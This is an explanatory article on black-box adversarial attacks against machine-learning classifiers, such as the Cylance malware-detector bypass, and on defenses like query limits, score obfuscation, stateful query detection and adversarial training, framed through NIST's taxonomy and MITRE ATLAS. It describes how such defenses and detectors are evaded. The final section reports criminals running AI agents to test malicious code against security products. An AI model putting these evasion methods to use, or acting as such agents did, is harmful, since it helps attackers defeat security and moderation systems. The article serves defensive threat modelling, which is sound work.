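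Removing the scores from the headers would have deprived the researchers of their training data, but it might not have prevented the attack. A sender who can find out whether messages get through still has a label for each one. Papernot's team had shown that labels could be enough to train a useful proxy, but they worked with images of digits, and copying an email filter this way might take far more queries.

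### Cylance's malware detector

Researchers at Skylight Cyber got Cylance's antivirus product to accept malicious files. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* describes the attack in six steps. The result is a "universal bypass string", a block of text that works when added to many different malicious files.

Skylight's account, which the AI Incident Database quotes, describes careful analysis of the product's "engine and model". The researchers studied how the product extracted features from a file and found that it relied heavily on strings, the readable text inside a program. They also found a strong bias in favor of one video game. According to SC Media, the bias arose because Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

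The researchers added strings from the game to malicious files without changing the malware itself. The product scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign), and the added strings raised the score of a version of the hacking tool Mimikatz from −852 to +999. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

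This attack is better labeled gray-box than black-box. Skylight's researchers had studied the engine and knew which features mattered before they made the bypass, and NIST lists knowledge of the feature representation as an example of gray-box knowledge. NIST's black-box attacker has no such information. The argument for black-box is that Skylight was an outside company examining a commercial product, and it could submit files and see scores. The attack doesn't meet NIST's general definition of white-box, because taking a product apart doesn't reveal all of its training data.

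Of ATLAS's variants, manual modification best fits the Cylance case. The researchers used their knowledge of the model to choose what to add, and they didn't need an algorithm to search for a new change for each file. The "realized" label on manual modification must come from another case, because ATLAS classifies the Cylance case as an exercise.

Skylight discovered the bypass through a gray-box attack, but others could have reused it in black-box attacks. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that unsophisticated attackers could exploit the weakness just by appending strings. An attacker with a copy of the right strings would need no knowledge of the model and no queries.

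Limiting queries to a cloud service would do little against researchers who can study Cylance's product itself, and nothing against someone who already has a working bypass. Cylance deployed a patch automatically, and products that had connected to its services since July 21, 2019 should have received it. CERT/CC said it was unclear whether the patch would stop all similar methods.

A separate record of an attack on an antimalware model is a much clearer example of black-box transfer. According to PromptRiskDB, researchers used a gradient-based algorithm to alter malicious files until the files evaded a proxy model, and most of them then evaded the target too.

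### Palo Alto Networks' tests

ATLAS also includes two tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, one on a detector of malware traffic and the other on a detector of domain names that botnets generate. In the traffic test, researchers altered packet headers, and the model classified the packets as benign with more than 80% confidence, according to PromptRiskDB. They had trained the model on data similar to the production system's. That gave them much more knowledge than an outsider would have, so the result is weak evidence about what a black-box attacker could do.

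## How security teams use the two frameworks

Suppose a company runs an image-moderation service. Websites send it the pictures their users upload, and its classifier labels each one "allow" or "block". One customer is an online marketplace that bans fireworks. A seller wants to post a photo of fireworks that the classifier will allow and buyers will still recognize.

The company's security team can describe the attacker in NIST's terms and the attack in ATLAS's. All the numbers here are illustrative:

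| Part of the threat model | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a banned photo published (an integrity violation) |
| Knowledge | The marketplace's public rules, but nothing about the model or its training (black-box) |
| Capabilities | Control over the photo, and query access through accounts that anyone can open |
| Output seen | "Allow" or "block", with no score |
| Query budget | 1,000 queries per account per day, with up to fifty accounts |
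| ATLAS steps | Inference API access (T0040), perhaps a proxy model (T0005), crafting the photo (T0043), verification (T0042), evasion (T0015) |
| Defenses | Query limits, no scores, detection of related queries, a hardened model |
| Tests | A label-only attack with 20,000 queries, transfer attacks, simple edits by hand, and a white-box attack on the team's own copy |

The team has to work out the query budget itself, because NIST's list of capabilities includes query access but not the number of queries. This budget determines which attacks the team should expect.

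### What a query limit achieves

At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 20,000 queries takes one account 20 days. Fifty accounts sending 400 queries each can finish within a day. If the team cuts the limit to 100 queries a day, one account needs 200 days and fifty accounts need four. But a busy website may send thousands of pictures a day, so the company could only impose such a limit on new or unverified accounts.

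The same limit has very different effects on other attacks:

| Attack | Queries | One account | Fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only search for one photo | 20,000 | 20 days | Within a day |
| Small proxy, as in Papernot's 800-query attacks | 800 | Within a day | Within a day |
| Close copy of the model | 6 million | More than 16 years | 120 days |
| Transfer from a proxy trained on public photos | None before the real attempt | No delay | No delay |

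*D-ADD* (2025), which describes a detector for model stealing, gives 6 million as the number of queries one well-known method needs to make a good copy. A proxy for a transfer attack can be much cruder, though one for photographs would probably take more than Papernot's 800 queries.

Setting up fifty accounts also takes some effort. *D-ADD* notes that providers commonly restrict how many accounts each user can create, and a company that asks for a payment card or proof of identity makes this harder still. A query limit therefore slows down a casual attacker and gives the team time to notice a persistent one.

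It does not address the last row of the table. If the seller prepares the picture on such a proxy and posts it on the marketplace, the moderation service receives a single query, from the marketplace's account rather than the seller's.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can circumvent query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. They are discussing model extraction, but the warning applies fairly directly to evasion, because an attacker who trains a proxy on the service's answers sends the same kind of queries.

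### Giving attackers less information

MITRE's mitigations for black-box techniques also include reducing the detail in a model's output. The moderation service already withholds its scores, which rules out score-based attacks and means an attacker who relies on queries needs many more of them. But some customers may want scores to set their own thresholds. If the company offers scores to any account, the attacker will open that kind of account.

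Researchers have tried to get around this by altering the scores without changing the label. Let L be the margin, the score of the correct category minus the highest score among the others. An attacker wants to push L below zero. A 2022 defense called AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and, in its simplest version, reports

D(L) = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊L/τ⌋ means L/τ rounded down. If τ is 8, a true margin of 6 appears as 2, and a true margin of 5 appears as 3. The attacker has made progress but sees the margin grow, so they discard the change.

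An attacker who suspects this can instead keep changes that make the reported margin grow. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent that. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes an attack that beats the later version by alternately pushing the reported margin down and up, switching direction whenever progress stops. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

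Fu and colleagues' replacement breaks each interval into many narrow bands. A better adversarial example gets a lower reported margin in some bands and a higher one in others, and the attacker can't tell which band they are in. The replacement outperformed AAA on ImageNet, even against attacks adapted to it. Fu and colleagues say that it neither helps nor harms the defense against label-only attacks, because it leaves every label unchanged. An attacker who finds the scores useless can therefore switch to a label-only attack and search for the decision boundary.

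Altered scores can also mislead honest customers. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the model's raw outputs by a random factor and acknowledges that this distorts confidence scores, which harms customers who rely on them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes altering the scores in a more controlled way, so that the slope an attacker estimates points in the wrong direction. Its theoretical analysis concludes that attackers need more queries, which is a weaker result than stopping them.

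### Detecting an attack from its queries

An attacker searching for a model's decision boundary sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. A detector can look for them, but one that examines each account separately fails when the attacker uses several accounts. Blacklight, a widely studied detector, compares queries across all accounts. It computes short fingerprints from sections of each picture and flags a query if too many of its fingerprints match those of earlier queries.

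Attackers have found ways around Blacklight too. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents a label-only attack whose queries vary enough that Blacklight never flagged it. Another attack adds random changes to its queries so that fewer fingerprints match. The defender can treat weaker matches as suspicious, but then the detector flags more innocent customers, such as someone who submits successive frames from a security camera.

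*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check to distinguish attack queries from camera frames. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's scores during an attack depend on one another in a way that scores for camera frames shouldn't. The company can run this check even if customers see only labels, because it still has the scores.

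The combined detector caught up to 100% of attacks, including HopSkipJumpAttack and Square Attack, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. Lee and colleagues give figures of 97% and 42% for other leading detectors. But 6% is still a lot for a busy service. If the company checks, say, 100,000 innocent query sequences a day, it could wrongly flag up to 6,000 of them, compared with perhaps ten real attacks. The team could slow flagged accounts down or look at them more closely, but it couldn't reasonably ban them all.

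A detector of this kind can't catch the seller who sends one finished picture, because it has nothing to compare the picture with. The team could instead examine each picture for signs of tampering, but Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found detecting adversarial examples to be as hard as building a model that resists them.

### Hardening the model

Adversarial training, the most common way to harden a model, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It's the only one of these defenses that directly addresses a transfer attack without queries, because it changes how the model responds to the altered picture.

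*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with each attack limited to changing each color value in an image by at most 4/255 of its range. Adversarial training cut the success rate of Square Attack from 79.04% to 16.06%, and that of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, from 87.39% to 2.17%.

The marketplace's seller isn't bound by that limit, because visible changes are acceptable as long as buyers can recognize the fireworks. When Djilani and colleagues allowed changes four times as large and doubled the number of queries for query-only attacks, the gap between ordinary and hardened models narrowed. The team should set the limit for its tests at the point where a listing photo becomes too distorted to attract buyers.

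Vassilev and colleagues note that hardening a model through adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. A moderation service would then block more innocent photos or publish more banned ones.

Published hardened models can also help attackers. Against one highly robust target, a transfer attack succeeded 0.53% of the time with an ordinary proxy and 8.16% with a hardened one. Against an ordinary target, the success rate was 35 percentage points lower on average with hardened proxies. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of model the service uses can try both kinds of proxy, so the team should test with both.

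### Why secrecy doesn't replace white-box testing

A company that tests only black-box attacks because attackers can't see its model could miss weaknesses that white-box attacks would reveal. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, on the hardened model where Square Attack, a black-box attack, succeeded about 16% of the time, AutoAttack, a standard white-box attack, succeeded on 43.84% of images. On a much larger hardened model, the rates were 8.65% for Square Attack and 25.98% for AutoAttack.

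Those extra failures are weaknesses in the model whether or not today's black-box attackers can find them. Attackers may find them later with a better proxy or a more efficient search, or someone may leak the weights. The team already has the weights, so it can look for these weaknesses far more easily than an outsider.

A white-box test alone isn't enough either. One model in the study combined a hardened network with an ordinary one and ranked second against AutoAttack, but many transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against models ranked much lower. Djilani and colleagues suggest this happened because the attackers' proxy models resembled the ordinary network.

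Testers also need to adapt their attack to the defense, whatever access they have. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who bypassed 13 published defenses by designing attacks for them, and the result against AAA is a more recent example. If the moderation company alters its scores as a defense, testers should know exactly how before they attack.

### Who uses the frameworks in practice

HEART is an open-source Python library for testing AI models. Its guide *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* demonstrates black-box testing by using the library to attack a classifier that sorts drone images into six categories, such as "building" and "oil tanker".

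The first attempt, with HopSkipJumpAttack, returned most of the ten images unchanged because it found no starting point for them. The attack needs a picture with a different label before it can begin, and the guide's settings allowed only one random try at finding one. A real attacker could start with any picture that the model already puts in another category, so a tester would be wrong to take this result as evidence that the model is robust.

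The guide then adds simulated laser beams to the images, and accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The test used ten images, so the model got only three more wrong, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on a larger set. The beams are visible, and they are closer to what an attacker could do to a real scene than faint noise across a whole image is.

The guide documents people testing against black-box attacks, but it doesn't mention NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS, and such testing requires neither. To use the result in a threat model, a team would still have to add the attacker's goal, the number of queries and the largest acceptable change.

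Conversely, NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), cites both frameworks but shows little sign of using them. The draft adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and lists ATLAS and the 2025 edition of the taxonomy among the references that informed it. This is weak evidence of independent adoption, since the draft is NIST's own and seven of its nine authors were at MITRE.

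The draft lists AML.M0002, the ATLAS mitigation for reducing output detail, as a reference for how organizations using AI in their defenses should share public updates about recovery from an incident. The only accompanying advice is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". It's hard to see how a mitigation about model outputs would help a team write a public statement.

The December 2025 version is a preliminary draft, so its entries may change. In November 2026, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026, but the page lists no later draft.

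Analysts could in principle use MITRE's D3FEND catalog to find defenses against an ATLAS technique. The catalog links attacks to defenses through the digital artifacts that both involve, such as files and network traffic. In August 2026, however, its entry for black-box optimization (AML.T0043.001) had a definition but listed no artifacts, and therefore no countermeasures. MITRE invited readers to contribute artifacts.

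NIST's taxonomy makes more substantial use of ATLAS. In it, Vassilev and colleagues draw on the ATLAS case studies of Proofpoint, Cylance and Palo Alto Networks to describe evasion outside the laboratory. They use the catalog as evidence about attacks, which is different from a company using it to decide how to protect a product.

### What real attackers do

Security teams may face simpler attacks than the careful searches and proxy models described in black-box research. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites to steal passwords. The detector sends pages it can't classify with confidence to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, Apruzzese's team found 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign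 of optimization.

The sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so analysts would never have seen a page optimized so well that the detector confidently called it harmless. The study is good evidence that real attackers use simple methods, but weaker evidence that they use nothing else.

The other case involves ID.me, which verifies people's identities for US state agencies. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures and videos of other people. The figure includes only attempts that the company noticed, and it doesn't show how many succeeded.

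These cases should change the moderation team's threat model. A seller who crops the photo, blurs it or covers part of it with text may need only five or ten attempts. That is far below any practical query limit, and a detector that looks for thousands of similar queries probably won't notice it. The team should try such edits first, because they are easy to test and are the attacks it's most likely to face. In ATLAS they belong under manual modification, which is labeled "realized".

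The formal attacks are still useful because they measure how badly a model can fail against a capable attacker. Records of past incidents show only what attackers have done so far, and criminals have little reason to estimate gradients while blurring a logo still works. If the company blocks the simple edits, some criminals will have a reason to try something harder, and testing against a strong attack gives the team an idea of what would happen then.

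The effort involved may also be falling. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from the US Congress's audit agency, describes a June 2026 case in which criminals used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents also looked for new techniques in security research and matched them to cybersecurity frameworks, which GAO doesn't name. The case comes from industry reporting, and GAO's summary doesn't indicate whether the agents fooled any machine learning model or used the attacks in the research literature. But repeated testing against a product is the basic method of a black-box attack, and agents can do it with little human labor.
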